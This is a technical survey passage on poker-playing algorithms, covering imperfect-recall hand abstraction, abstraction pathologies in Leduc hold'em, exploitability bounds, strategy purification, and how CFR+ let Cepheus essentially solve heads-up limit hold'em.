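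Fu and colleagues define an algorithm's *resolution bound* as a division of the hands into classes that the algorithm can never split, whatever settings the user chooses. They start with the last round, where they put two hands in the same class if they win, tie and lose equally often against all possible opposing hands. Then they work backwards, putting two hands in the same class if they have the same probabilities of entering each class of the next round. They call the result *potential-aware outcome isomorphism* and prove that it is a resolution bound both for clustering by average strength and for potential-aware clustering with earth mover's distance, when a program clusters each round without using earlier ones.

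Leduc hold'em, played with two jacks, two queens and two kings, shows the construction on a small scale. Each player has one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A pair beats any unpaired card, and otherwise the higher private card wins. The opponent can hold any of the four remaining cards:

| Private card, shared card | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
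| JJ, QQ, KK | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| QK, KJ, KQ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| JQ, JK, QJ | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The nine possible hands form only three classes, but hands in the same class can call for different play. A player with a pair of jacks may face a king, while a player with a pair of kings cannot because both kings are accounted for. An opponent who raised in the first round probably holds a strong card, so the player with jacks can expect to face kings more often and should adjust the betting. Averaging over all opposing cards does not account for this difference between the hands.

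In Texas hold'em, the loss is much greater in the later rounds. The table compares the number of classes after lossless merging with what each kind of description can distinguish:

| Round | Lossless merging | Present and future only | Adding the classes of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
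| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

On the river, each hand faces only 990 possible opposing hands, and many quite different hands win, tie and lose against the same numbers of them. A program that sorts river hands only by their chances of winning, tying and losing can therefore use at most 20,687 buckets, however much memory it has. Johanson and colleagues' largest abstraction already had 18,630. Hands on the turn can differ more, because each faces 45,540 combinations of opposing hand and river card.

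The last column of the table uses *full-recall outcome isomorphism*, in which Fu and colleagues label each hand with its class in the current round and every earlier round, and merge hands only if all the labels match. In Leduc hold'em, this separates the pairs of jacks, queens and kings, because their private cards belonged to different classes in the first round, and leaves seven classes instead of three.

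To test whether the lost distinctions matter, Fu and colleagues designed *Numeral211 hold'em*. Its deck has 40 cards, with no jacks, queens or kings. Each player gets two private cards. One shared card appears before the second round of betting and another before the third. The best three-card hand wins. Lossless merging leaves 62,020 different hands in the last round. The description without history distinguishes 3,957 of them, and the one with history 51,228.

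Fu and colleagues solved the abstract games with CFR and measured the exploitability of the strategies in the full game. The strategies that ignored history were much more exploitable than those that used it, which were nearly as good as those from lossless merging. But the abstraction with history had 13 times as many classes in the last round. With the same amount of memory, a program might still do better to ignore history and make finer distinctions about the present.

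### KrwEmd: clustering on past chances of winning

A fair comparison needed an algorithm that uses history and produces any chosen number of buckets. The class labels can't be clustered this way because they have no natural distance between them, so class 12 need not be closer to class 13 than to class 900. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaced each label with the hand's chances of losing, tying and winning at that stage. A third-round hand then has nine numbers, three for each round so far.

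This simpler description loses little information. In the last round of Numeral211 hold'em, it distinguishes 51,070 hands, while the class labels distinguish 51,228. On the river in Texas hold'em, it distinguishes about 577 million, 90% as many as the labels do.

KrwEmd computes the earth mover's distance between two hands separately for each round. Moving probability from losing to tying or from tying to winning counts as one step, and from losing to winning as two. The algorithm multiplies each round's distance by a weight, adds the results, and clusters the hands with k-means. For example, suppose that three hands never tie and have these chances of winning:

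| Hand | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without ties, the distance for one round is twice the difference in the chance of winning. With weights of 7 for the current round, 5 for the previous round and 3 for the first, the distance from A to B is 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.6. The distance from A to C is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. Under KrwEmd, A is therefore closer to C, which was also strong in round 2. A method that ignores history would treat A and B as identical, because they differ only in earlier rounds.

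In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues gave KrwEmd as many buckets as the best possible description without history (100, 2,250 and 3,957 in the three rounds). KrwEmd's strategies were less exploitable than that description's with every set of weights tested. The best weights were 7, 5 and 3, starting with the current round, and the worst were 3, 5 and 7, which give the earliest round the most weight.

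The second experiment compared KrwEmd with the two established methods, clustering by average strength and potential-aware clustering with earth mover's distance. All three methods used 100, 225 and 396 buckets. KrwEmd again gave less exploitable strategies with every set of weights, but the best weights, which were 16, 4 and 1 in the last round, fell more steeply than in the first experiment.

| Method | Average time to cluster | Passes of k-means |
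|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 11 s | 12, until nothing changed |
| KrwEmd | 341 s | 97, until nothing changed |
| Potential-aware, earth mover's distance | 1,428 s | stopped at 1,000 |

The potential-aware method had trouble converging because it used an approximate distance that could change with the order in which two hands were compared. It might therefore perform better with exact distances. KrwEmd can compute its distances exactly because each histogram has only three entries.

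Both experiments measured exploitability in two ways. Both players used the abstraction in the first, while the opponent in the second saw every distinction between hands, much as in CFR-BR. The methods ranked in the same order on both measures. This agreement matters because Johanson and colleagues had found the first measure unreliable in Texas hold'em.

### From the test game to Texas hold'em

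Numeral211 hold'em is small enough for researchers to solve many abstractions and compute their exploitability exactly. It also has the three rounds needed to show the effect of ignoring history. In Texas hold'em, ignoring history removes only about 8% of the distinctions on the flop, so a two-round game would show little effect.

Fu and colleagues expect their results to carry over directly to Texas hold'em, but programs for that game have far fewer buckets relative to the number of hands. In the second experiment, KrwEmd sorted 51,070 last-round hands into 396 buckets, or about 129 hands per bucket. If a Texas hold'em program had 9,000 river buckets, each would cover about 64,000 hands that KrwEmd can distinguish. When Fu and colleagues reduced the number of buckets in the test game, the best weights shifted further towards the current round, so information from earlier rounds may help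 less in Texas hold'em.

Clustering would also take much longer. The time for each k-means pass is roughly proportional to the number of hands times the number of buckets, so sorting the river hands into 9,000 buckets would take about 250,000 times as much work as clustering in the test game. At the same speed and with the same number of passes, one processor core would need nearly three years. Many processors could share this work, and Fu and colleagues suggest distributed computing and approximate algorithms as the next step.

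Their experiments also did not include Johanson and colleagues' eight opponent groups, which recover some of the lost distinctions without using history. In Leduc hold'em, for example, a jack with a shared queen and a queen with a shared jack each tie with one opposing card and lose to three. Comparing them with each opposing card separately reveals a difference, since the first ties with a jack and the second with a queen. Testing KrwEmd against this method would show how much history adds when a program already distinguishes between opponent groups.

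## Leduc hold'em: when a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

A finer abstraction, which distinguishes more hands or allows more bets, can give a more exploitable strategy. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) reports many such cases from tests on Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. Poker researchers had long assumed that a finer abstraction would improve a program's play.

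### The game and its abstractions

Leduc hold'em is the six-card game from the previous section, with one private card for each player and one shared card. Each player antes one chip. In the limit version, bets and raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second. Each round allows at most two bets and raises in total.

The abstractions group the private cards. The finest, J.Q.K, separates all three ranks, while JQ.K merges jacks with queens, J.QK merges queens with kings, and JQK merges all three. Once the shared card appears, the player learns only whether it pairs their private card, so even J.Q.K loses information. A player with an unpaired queen cannot tell whether the shared card is a jack or a king, although the queen loses to three of the opponent's four possible cards if it is a jack and to only one if it is a king.

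The two players can have different abstractions. For each combination, Waugh and colleagues solved the abstract game with the sequence form and CPLEX, as Gala did, then computed the exploitability of player 1's strategy in the full game. The results below are in small bets (two chips each) per hand. The "opponent" in the table is player 1's opponent in the abstract game, and the best reply used to measure exploitability is unrestricted.

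| Player 1's abstraction | Opponent has no abstraction | Opponent uses J.Q.K | Opponent uses JQ.K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.491 | 0.349 |
| J.Q.K | 0.055 | 0.360 | 0.401 |
| JQ.K | 0.069 | 0.274 | 0.272 |

When neither player can tell jacks from queens, the exploitability is 0.272. Letting both players tell them apart (the J.Q.K abstraction) raises it by about a third, to 0.360. Competition teams made this kind of refinement whenever they could solve a larger game. If player 1 sees everything while the opponent keeps J.Q.K, exploitability rises to 0.491. A coarser abstraction can also be worse. When both players use JQK, which groups all three ranks together, exploitability is 0.756, and player 1 would do better to give up every hand and lose the ante of 0.5 small bets.

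Restricting the bets had similar effects. In a no-limit version with 12 chips per player, the full game allowed twelve bet sizes. When both players could only go all-in, player 1's strategy was exploitable for 0.238 chips per hand. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised this to 0.373, but with four bet sizes it fell to 0.094.

An abstract game can have many equilibria, so the solver might have picked bad ones. To check this, Waugh and colleagues wrote a second linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of an abstract game. For J.Q.K against J.Q.K, that strategy had an exploitability of 0.358, still well above the 0.274 for JQ.K against J.Q.K. The choice of equilibrium mattered more with no abstraction for player 1 and J.QK for the opponent, where the solver had returned a strategy with an exploitability of 0.346 and the best was 0.233.

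### Preparing for the wrong opponent

A solution of the abstract game is optimal against an opponent who has only the options in that game. Refining player 1's abstraction gives player 1 more ways to exploit the opponent's restrictions, but a real opponent doesn't have those restrictions. For example, an opponent using J.Q.K with an unpaired queen must answer a bet the same way whether the shared card is a jack or a king. If player 1 can see the card, player 1's strategy in the solution can exploit this.

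The rock-paper-scissors variant in which a win counts double if either player chose Scissors shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose that the abstraction leaves out the opponent's Scissors. The table gives player 1's solution of each abstract game and its exploitability in the full game:

| Player 1 may play | Opponent may play Rock or Paper | Opponent may play all three |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | always Rock; 1 | always Rock; 1 |
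| Rock or Paper | always Paper; 2 | Rock 0.4, Paper 0.6; 0.4 |
| all three | Paper 0.8, Scissors 0.2; 1.6 | Rock 0.4, Paper 0.4, Scissors 0.2; 0 |

In the middle column, adding Paper to player 1's options doubles the exploitability. Paper never loses to Rock or Paper, so player 1 always plays it, and a real opponent can win 2 points every round with Scissors.

Refining only the opponent's abstraction can also make a player's strategy more exploitable. If the opponent can play only Scissors, player 1 always plays Rock, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent can also play Paper, player 1 plays Rock with probability 0.4 and Scissors with probability 0.6. An opponent in the full game can then play Rock and win 1.2 points on average.

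Waugh and colleagues give another matrix game in which the coarse abstraction has a range of solutions, including one that is optimal in the full game. Adding one option for the opponent leaves a single solution, which is worse in the full game than any in that range.

### When refinement cannot hurt

In the last column of the rock-paper-scissors table, every refinement helps. Waugh and colleagues proved that refining player 1's abstraction never makes the solution more exploitable if the opponent has no abstraction. Player 1's solution then guarantees

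max over x in X of (min over y of u(x, y)),

where X contains the strategies that player 1's abstraction allows and y can be any opponent strategy in the full game. A finer abstraction makes X larger, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

If the opponent is unrestricted, the abstract game must contain all of the opponent's information sets. These make up about half of the total in limit hold'em, so even an extremely coarse abstraction for player 1 reduces the total only by about half. But in Johanson and colleagues' CFR-BR experiments, leaving the opponent unrestricted cut exploitability by about two-thirds in one perfect-recall abstraction.

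In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu and colleagues restated the theorem for a class of games that includes Texas hold'em. Their version supports how they test a card abstraction, which is against an opponent who sees every distinction. It also requires perfect recall, so it does not cover the imperfect-recall abstractions that many strong poker programs use.

### Bounding the loss

The monotonicity theorem compares two abstractions but does not show how exploitable either solution is. Researchers tried to calculate an upper limit on exploitability from the differences between the information sets that an abstraction merges.

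Lanctot and colleagues proved such a bound in 2012 for strategies that CFR computes in certain imperfect-recall abstractions. It applied only if the subtrees below merged information sets matched and their chance probabilities differed only by a constant factor. The bound grew with the number of information sets and used the largest payoff difference at any leaf, even if play was unlikely to reach that leaf.

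Kroer and Sandholm gave bounds for perfect-recall abstractions in 2014. Their 2018 paper, *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, extended this work to imperfect recall and allowed chance probabilities to differ more freely. The 2018 bound grows with the number of decisions a player can face in one play of the game, and it weights payoff differences by how likely chance makes them. In poker, replacing a pair of aces with a pair of kings or a pair of twos changes the winner against at least one opposing hand. Kings and twos are therefore equally unlike aces when measured by the largest payoff difference, but the weighted measure puts kings much closer to aces.

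The bound applies if the leaves below merged information sets can be paired off so that the players make the same moves, as seen in the abstract game, on the way to both leaves in a pair. All payoffs must be zero or more, which can be arranged by adding a constant. For each information set I in the full game, there are three kinds of error:

- R, the payoff error, is the difference between the payoffs at paired leaves.
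- T, the transition error, is the total difference in the probabilities of later chance moves, times the largest payoff.
- D, the distribution error, is the total difference in the probabilities that chance gives to the nodes within the information set, times the largest payoff.

If I is merged with several others, the bound uses the worst match. In an equilibrium of the abstract game, a player can then gain no more by changing strategy in the full game than

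the sum over I of P(I) × [2 × (R + T) + D].

Here P(I) is the probability of reaching information set I if the player plays towards it. The sum covers the information sets that a single plan can reach, and we choose the plan that makes the sum largest.

For example, suppose the pot holds four chips after the opponent's forced bet in the last round, and player 1 has two chips left. Folding leaves player 1 with two chips, while calling leaves six after a win and none after a loss. Player 1 is equally likely to hold hand A, which wins 40% of the time, or hand B, which wins 30%. Calling is worth 2.4 chips with A and 1.8 with B, so the best plan is to call with A and fold B, for an average of 2.2 chips.

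If the abstraction merges the hands, calling is worth 2.1 on average and folding 2, so player 1 always calls. The actual loss from merging is 0.1 chips. In the bound, R is zero because the payoffs match, and T is zero because no cards remain to be dealt. The opponent's probability of holding a losing hand differs by 0.1 between A and B, as does the probability of holding a winning hand. The largest payoff to either player is 6, so D = (0.1 + 0.1) × 6 = 1.2. The two hands have the same error and their probabilities add up to 1, so the bound is 1.2 chips, twelve times the actual loss.

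Kroer and Sandholm tested their bound on *die-roll poker*, in which each player rolls a private die before each of two betting rounds and the higher total wins. By the end, a player can have any of 36 combinations of rolls. When these were merged into only one or two groups, the bound was larger than the biggest payoff in the game, so it was useless. With eight groups, it was lower than the loss from always folding. With eleven, it was zero, because two dice have eleven possible totals and only the total affects the result.

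They also ran CFR on versions in which the players' rolls were correlated, so that merging changed the chance probabilities. The bound ranged from about 1 to about 100 times the players' actual regrets. Even with the strongest correlation, the two players' combined regret fell to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding.

### Finding a good abstraction

A program could in principle use the bound to choose an abstraction, but Kroer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether an abstraction of a given size can meet a given bound is NP-complete, even in a one-player game with two levels.

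The problem is easier if the program merges information sets at only one level and their payoffs are on the same scale. The errors then behave like distances, since the error from merging A with C is at most the error from merging A with B plus the error from merging B with C. If only the players' moves determine which information set they reach, a standard clustering algorithm finds an abstraction whose bound is at most twice the smallest possible. If chance determines which one they reach, as in a deal of cards, the errors add up differently, and Kroer and Sandholm knew of no earlier work on the resulting clustering problem. The factor of two also no longer holds if the program abstracts several levels one after another, because merging at one level affects which merges are possible at the next.

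The best practical abstractions do not meet the condition that paired leaves follow the same moves in the abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, dropped this condition and derived an exact formula for the error. But the formula depends on the strategy, so a program can't use it to choose an abstraction before solving the game. They also gave a counterexample showing that some games need a condition of this kind for a bound to rule out large errors in advance.

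In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm's *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* still described existing general-purpose abstraction methods as "not very scalable". Their method learns from records of play which actions are similar, much as a language program learns which words are similar. It produced useful abstractions but did not beat methods designed for a particular game.

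Another approach repairs the abstraction during the calculation. In *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) start with a coarse abstraction and run a fast version of CFR. If the strategies improve more slowly than CFR guarantees in the full game, the program restores some of the missing distinctions. This process provably approaches an equilibrium of the full game. In the best case, the final abstraction needed 0.9% as many information sets as the full game.

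### What happened in larger games

The examples in Leduc hold'em prove that a finer abstraction can give a worse strategy, but they don't show that this usually happens. Waugh and colleagues noted that, roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest abstract game had won the annual computer poker competition each year. Sandholm later reported that finer abstractions generally produced stronger programs in large games. In limit hold'em, they also produced less exploitable programs.

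Recent experiments on parts of no-limit hold'em show the same trend. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) solved two endgames that start on the turn, sorting hands into buckets by average strength. As the number of buckets rose from 20 to 100, exploitability fell from 3.4% to 1.0% of the pot in one endgame and from 10.9% to 2.6% in the other. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a fall from 0.53% to 0.19% for river endgames as the number of buckets rose from 20 to 200.

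These comparisons do not directly test the effect that Waugh and colleagues found in Leduc hold'em, where the finer abstraction keeps every distinction of the coarser one and adds more. K-means clusters the hands separately for each number of buckets, so two hands that are in different buckets when there are 20 may share a bucket when there are 100.

The number of buckets also matters less than how the program assigns hands to them. In the first turn endgame, 50 buckets filled at random gave an exploitability of 13.1% of the pot, about four times the figure for 20 buckets based on average strength. When the buckets also accounted for how much a hand's strength could change on the river, 50 of them gave 0.53%, compared with 1.0% for 100 buckets based on average strength alone.

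### Rounding away small probabilities

A solution may also depend too closely on the details of its abstraction. For example, it may give a move a 3% probability only because of how the abstraction grouped the hands, or because the solver stopped early. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, therefore changed the move probabilities after solving. *Thresholding* removes moves below a chosen probability and rescales the others. With a threshold of 0.15, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. *Purification* always selects the most likely move, and chooses at random only to break ties.

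Against an optimal opponent, purification improved 19 of the 24 abstract strategies tested for Leduc hold'em. When both players used the J.Q.K abstraction, it reduced the average loss from 0.046 small bets per hand to 0.002. Purification worsened the other five strategies, and in each of those cases at least one player used JQK, the coarsest abstraction.

In the 2010 competition, the researchers entered two no-limit programs that differed only in their rounding. One used purification and the other used a threshold of 0.15. The purified program won the event for total winnings. It beat the thresholded program by 0.08 big blinds per hand and did better against all but one of the other entrants.

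Purification makes a strategy more predictable, so it might be expected to increase exploitability. Ganzfried and colleagues measured this for two limit hold'em programs, their own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, in small bets per hand:

| Moves removed | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.464 | 0.235 |
| below 5% | 0.326 | 0.244 |
| below 15% | 0.318 | 0.259 |
| below 25% | 0.335 | 0.278 |
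| all but the most likely | 0.350 | 0.437 |

Some rounding made GS6 much less exploitable, but any rounding made Hyperborean more exploitable. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that GS6 had the coarser abstraction, so more of its small probabilities were errors. A program with a finer abstraction may need its small probabilities to conceal its cards.

### Match results and worst cases

Matches measure how well a program does against the opponents it meets. In the 2010 competition, 15 of the 17 entrants described by their developers played fixed strategies, so they could not learn to exploit a predictable program. Exploitability instead measures how well a program does against a perfect reply, which Ganzfried and colleagues consider too pessimistic for competitions, where opponents also rely on abstractions and have limited computing power.

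The two measures can rank strategies in opposite orders, even when the opponent in the match is optimal, because an optimal opponent does not try to exploit a strategy's weaknesses. In Leduc hold'em, using J.Q.K for player 1 and no abstraction for the opponent gave an exploitability of 0.055 small bets per hand, compared with 0.360 when both used J.Q.K. Yet against an optimal opponent, the first strategy lost 0.068 small bets per hand and the second lost 0.046. The match results are averages over both seats, while the exploitabilities are for player 1.

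The worst case matters more for a program that will play many hands against people, since a person can learn to beat it, as Billings did with PsOpti1.

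## Cepheus: limit hold'em solved without lossy abstraction

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, loses less than 0.001 small bets per hand even against the strongest possible counter-strategy, so an expert could not learn to beat it as Billings learned to beat PsOpti1. Cepheus merges hands only if they differ by an exchange of suits, which loses nothing. The researchers did not need buckets because they replaced the linear program with CFR+, a version of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). In CFR, two strategies play each other repeatedly, and the algorithm adjusts each one to correct its past mistakes.

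### Regret at a single decision

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A player's *regret* for a move is how much more they would have earned so far by always making that move. CFR keeps a separate regret for every move at every information set.

Three-card poker is a small example. Suppose player 1 always passes at the opening and both players otherwise follow Kuhn's observations, such as never folding a king. The only probabilities left to choose are c, the probability that player 1 calls a bet with the queen, and s, the probability that player 2 bluffs with the jack after a pass. In equilibrium, both are 1/3.

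When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 2 has either the king, which always bets, or the jack, which bets with probability s. When player 2 holds the jack after a pass, player 1 has the queen or the king. Leaving out the factor of 1/6 for each deal, the moves are worth:

- queen, fold: −1 − s
- queen, call: −2 + 2s
- jack, pass: −2
- jack, bet: −1 − 3c

These are *counterfactual values*. They weight each payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent let the player reach the decision, ignoring the probability of the player's own earlier moves. A player might always bet with some card but be set to fold it after passing, when calling would be better. Because the player never reaches that second decision, ordinary weights would leave the mistake uncorrected, and passing would continue to look bad. With counterfactual weights, regret for not calling builds up until the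 player corrects the fold, which makes passing look better.

Each iteration of CFR has four steps:

1. Compute the counterfactual value of each move and of the player's current mixture of moves.
2. Add the difference between the two to the regret for that move.
3. Set the next probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, or make all moves equally likely if no regret is positive. This rule is *regret matching*.
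4. Add the strategy just played to a running average.

The first two iterations look like this, if both players start with equal probabilities and update at the same time:

| | Queen: fold | Queen: call | Jack: pass | Jack: bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of the move | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Total regret | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
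| Iteration 2: probability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the move | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total regret | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| Iteration 3: probability | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

In the first iteration, player 2 bluffs too often, so player 1 switches to calling every time. But player 2 has stopped bluffing by then, so player 1 mostly folds in the third iteration. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach 1/3.

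### Why low regret gives a near-equilibrium

After two iterations, the average strategies are to call with the queen 3/4 of the time and to bluff with the jack 1/4 of the time. The players' largest total regrets are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing their sum by the two iterations and the 6 possible deals gives 1/12 of a dollar. The players could gain exactly this much in total if each switched to the best reply to the other's average strategy. Those replies are never to call with the queen and never to bluff with the jack.

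The general argument is short, and Waugh and Bagnell (2014) set it out in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*. Let x(t) and y(t) be the strategies in iteration t, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then for all alternative strategies x' and y',

- the average of u(x', y(t)) is at most the average of u(x(t), y(t)) plus ε;
- the average of u(x(t), y(t)) is at most the average of u(x(t), y') plus ε.

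Adding these gives u(x', Y) ≤ u(X, y') + 2ε, where X and Y are the average strategies. Setting y' = Y shows that player 1 cannot gain more than 2ε by leaving X, and setting x' = X shows that player 2 cannot gain more than 2ε by leaving Y. Averaging payoffs against a fixed strategy gives the payoff of the average strategy because the payoff is linear in each player's realisation weights. CFR therefore averages those weights rather than the move probabilities.

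This argument requires low regret for whole strategies, but CFR reduces regret at each information set separately. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. If another strategy would have done better, its advantage must come from better choices at particular information sets. The proof adds up these improvements from the last decisions back to the first, and perfect recall ensures that none is counted twice.

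Regret matching guarantees that the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. The basic bound also grows with the number of information sets, but for poker Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound that depends on the number of betting sequences and not on the number of hands. Even with the tighter bound, it would take more than 10^16 iterations to guarantee the accuracy that Cepheus reached in 1,579.

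### Two numbers per sequence

A CFR program stores two numbers for each sequence, the total regret for its last move and the total weight for the average strategy. In each iteration, it walks through the game tree, passing the probabilities of reaching each position down and the values back up. At each leaf, it computes the payoff from the cards and the pot, so it never stores the payoff matrix, which would take several hundred petabytes for limit hold'em even after merging suits. The two numbers per sequence take 262 terabytes at four bytes each.

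Zinkevich and colleagues first ran CFR on an abstraction of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. Each round had ten buckets, each of which split into ten in the next round. To save time, each iteration dealt only one sequence of buckets to each player and updated the 6,378 information sets the deal could reach. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy was exploitable for 0.0022 small bets per hand within the abstraction. In the full game, it beat a later version of PsOpti by 0.055 small bets per hand. It also beat strategies computed by the same method with five, six and eight buckets, by smaller margins as the number of buckets rose.

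By 2012, according to Bowling and colleagues, CFR had solved simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 38 billion information sets. The full game was about 360 times as large, even when hands that differ only by swapping suits are treated as the same.

### First-order methods

Like CFR, *first-order methods* can avoid storing the matrix. They keep the sequence form but replace the LP solver with a series of small steps, each based on how the payoff changes with the realisation weights. The steps need only the products Ay and x'A, which a program can compute by walking the tree.

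The difficulty is that a best reply can jump from one move to another when the opponent's weights change slightly. In the example above, player 1's best reply with the queen switches from folding to calling as s passes 1/3. Yurii Nesterov's *excessive gap technique*, which Gilpin and colleagues used for GS3, penalises strategies far from an even mixture so that the reply changes smoothly. It then gradually reduces the penalty while keeping a condition that limits the remaining error.

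The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many iterations, compared with 100 times under CFR's guarantee. But the constant in front of 1/T can be large. In the version that Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) tested in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, the constant doubles with every extra level of decisions.

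Kroer and colleagues compared the excessive gap technique with variants of CFR on river endgames from the Libratus match. The technique beat a version of CFR that included CFR+'s main improvement, but the complete CFR+ was slightly faster. Bowling and colleagues say that few competition teams adopted the excessive gap technique because CFR is simpler and works with sampling and imperfect-recall abstractions.

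The two approaches are more alike than they look. Waugh and Bagnell showed that CFR is roughly fictitious play in which each player makes a smoothed reply to the opponent's average strategy. They suggest this smoothing helps explain why CFR converges faster than its guaranteed rate.

### What CFR+ changed

Oskari Tammelin, a programmer with no university affiliation, devised CFR+. Its most important change is to reset any negative regret to zero after each iteration. In the three-card example, player 2's regret for bluffing with the jack is −2.25 after two iterations. From the third iteration, player 1 calls so seldom that bluffing would be profitable, but under ordinary CFR player 2 does not bluff again until the seventh, because the regret first has to rise above zero. With the reset, player 2 bluffs in the fourth.

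CFR+ makes three other changes:

- It updates the players in turn, so that one responds to the other's newest strategy.
- It covers the whole tree in every iteration instead of sampling deals.
- It gives iteration t a weight of t in the average, so that the poor early strategies count for less.

The last change makes ordinary CFR worse. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ converges at least as fast as 1/√T, the same bound as for CFR, but it is much faster in practice. On random payoff matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, CFR+ needed 83 iterations to reduce exploitability to 0.001, and CFR needed 510. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the practical rate of CFR+ at about 1/T.

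The researchers also noticed that CFR+'s latest strategy approached an equilibrium without averaging, although their theorems covered only the average strategy. Cepheus therefore uses the final strategy and does not need to store the average.

### The computation

Even without the average, the regrets were far too large for the cluster's main memory, so the program kept them on the machines' disks, compressed by a method that Tammelin also devised. The program multiplies each regret by a scaling factor and truncates it to a whole number. It then sorts the shared cards and private hands so that similar ones are next to each other, predicts each regret from earlier ones, and compresses only the errors. This reduced the regrets to about a thirteenth of their original size. Compression suits CFR+ because each iteration goes through all the regrets, so the program can unpack, update and repack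 them one block at a time.

Coarser rounding saves space but can stop the strategy from improving. When Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, the four coarsest did not reach an exploitability of 0.001 within 2,000 iterations. Johanson (2016) describes tuning this balance between accuracy, storage and time for limit hold'em in the thesis *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*.

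The researchers split the game at the end of the betting on the flop. The betting can reach that point in 63 ways, and there are 1,755 different flops if flops that differ only by swapping suits are counted as one, which gives 110,565 parts. One machine handled the play up to the split and sent each part the probability that each player held each hand. The other machines updated their parts and sent back the value of each hand.

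| | |
|---|---|
| Information sets after merging suits | 1.38 × 10^13 |
| Machines | 200, with 24 processor cores each |
| Iterations | 1,579, at about 61 minutes each |
| Total time | 68.5 days, or 900 years on one core |
| Disk space | 10.9 terabytes |
| Final exploitability | 0.000986 small bets per hand |

Some of this time went on an average strategy that the researchers discarded because it was more exploitable than the final one.

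They could measure the exploitability only because Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) had presented a faster way to find the best reply in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. The usual method goes through the whole game tree, which had seemed impossible for limit hold'em. The faster method handles together all the hands a player may hold in a given position. The least exploitable earlier strategy, which CFR-BR had produced in 2012, could lose 0.037 small bets per hand, nearly 40 times as much as Cepheus.

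On average, Cepheus's strategy for the dealer wins at least 0.0877 small bets per hand against any opponent, and its strategy for the other seat loses at most 0.0897. The game's value to the dealer therefore lies between these numbers, which proves the common belief that the dealer has a substantial advantage.

Cepheus's play only partly agrees with expert opinion. Strong players had argued about whether the dealer should open by just calling, and Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. As the dealer, it also hardly ever makes the last permitted raise before the flop, even with a pair of aces, while some strong players do so with many hands. In the other seat, it plays more hands than most people do. Cepheus is one near-equilibrium strategy, and other near-equilibrium strategies may play differently.

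Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus over two years. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 users who had played at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their results on the other half so that luck in the hands used for ranking would not affect the measurement. The top fifth lost an average of 0.087 small bets per hand, and the bottom fifth lost 0.225.

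### What "essentially solved" means

Games researchers call a game *weakly solved* if they have a strategy for each player that secures the value of the game from the start. Cepheus only comes close to this, so Bowling and colleagues had to decide how close was enough. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off, or about 61 million hands, always making the best reply to Cepheus. If the standard deviation is 5 small bets per hand, a player who wins less than about 0.00105 small bets per hand on average has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind at the end. Bowling and colleagues rounded this to 0.001 and called the game *essentially* weakly solved if the strategy's exploitability was below that.

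The imaginary player would expect to win about 60,000 small bets from Cepheus in a lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. A computer opponent could play far more hands and eventually show that the strategy is not exact, so the threshold is based on how much a human can play rather than on a mathematical boundary.

The game's exact equilibrium and value remain unknown. The guarantee applies only to the game as a whole, from the deal onwards. As with Gala's strategies, it does not ensure that Cepheus fully exploits an opponent's mistake. It also does not cover games with more players or other bet sizes.

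### What Koller and Pfeffer got wrong

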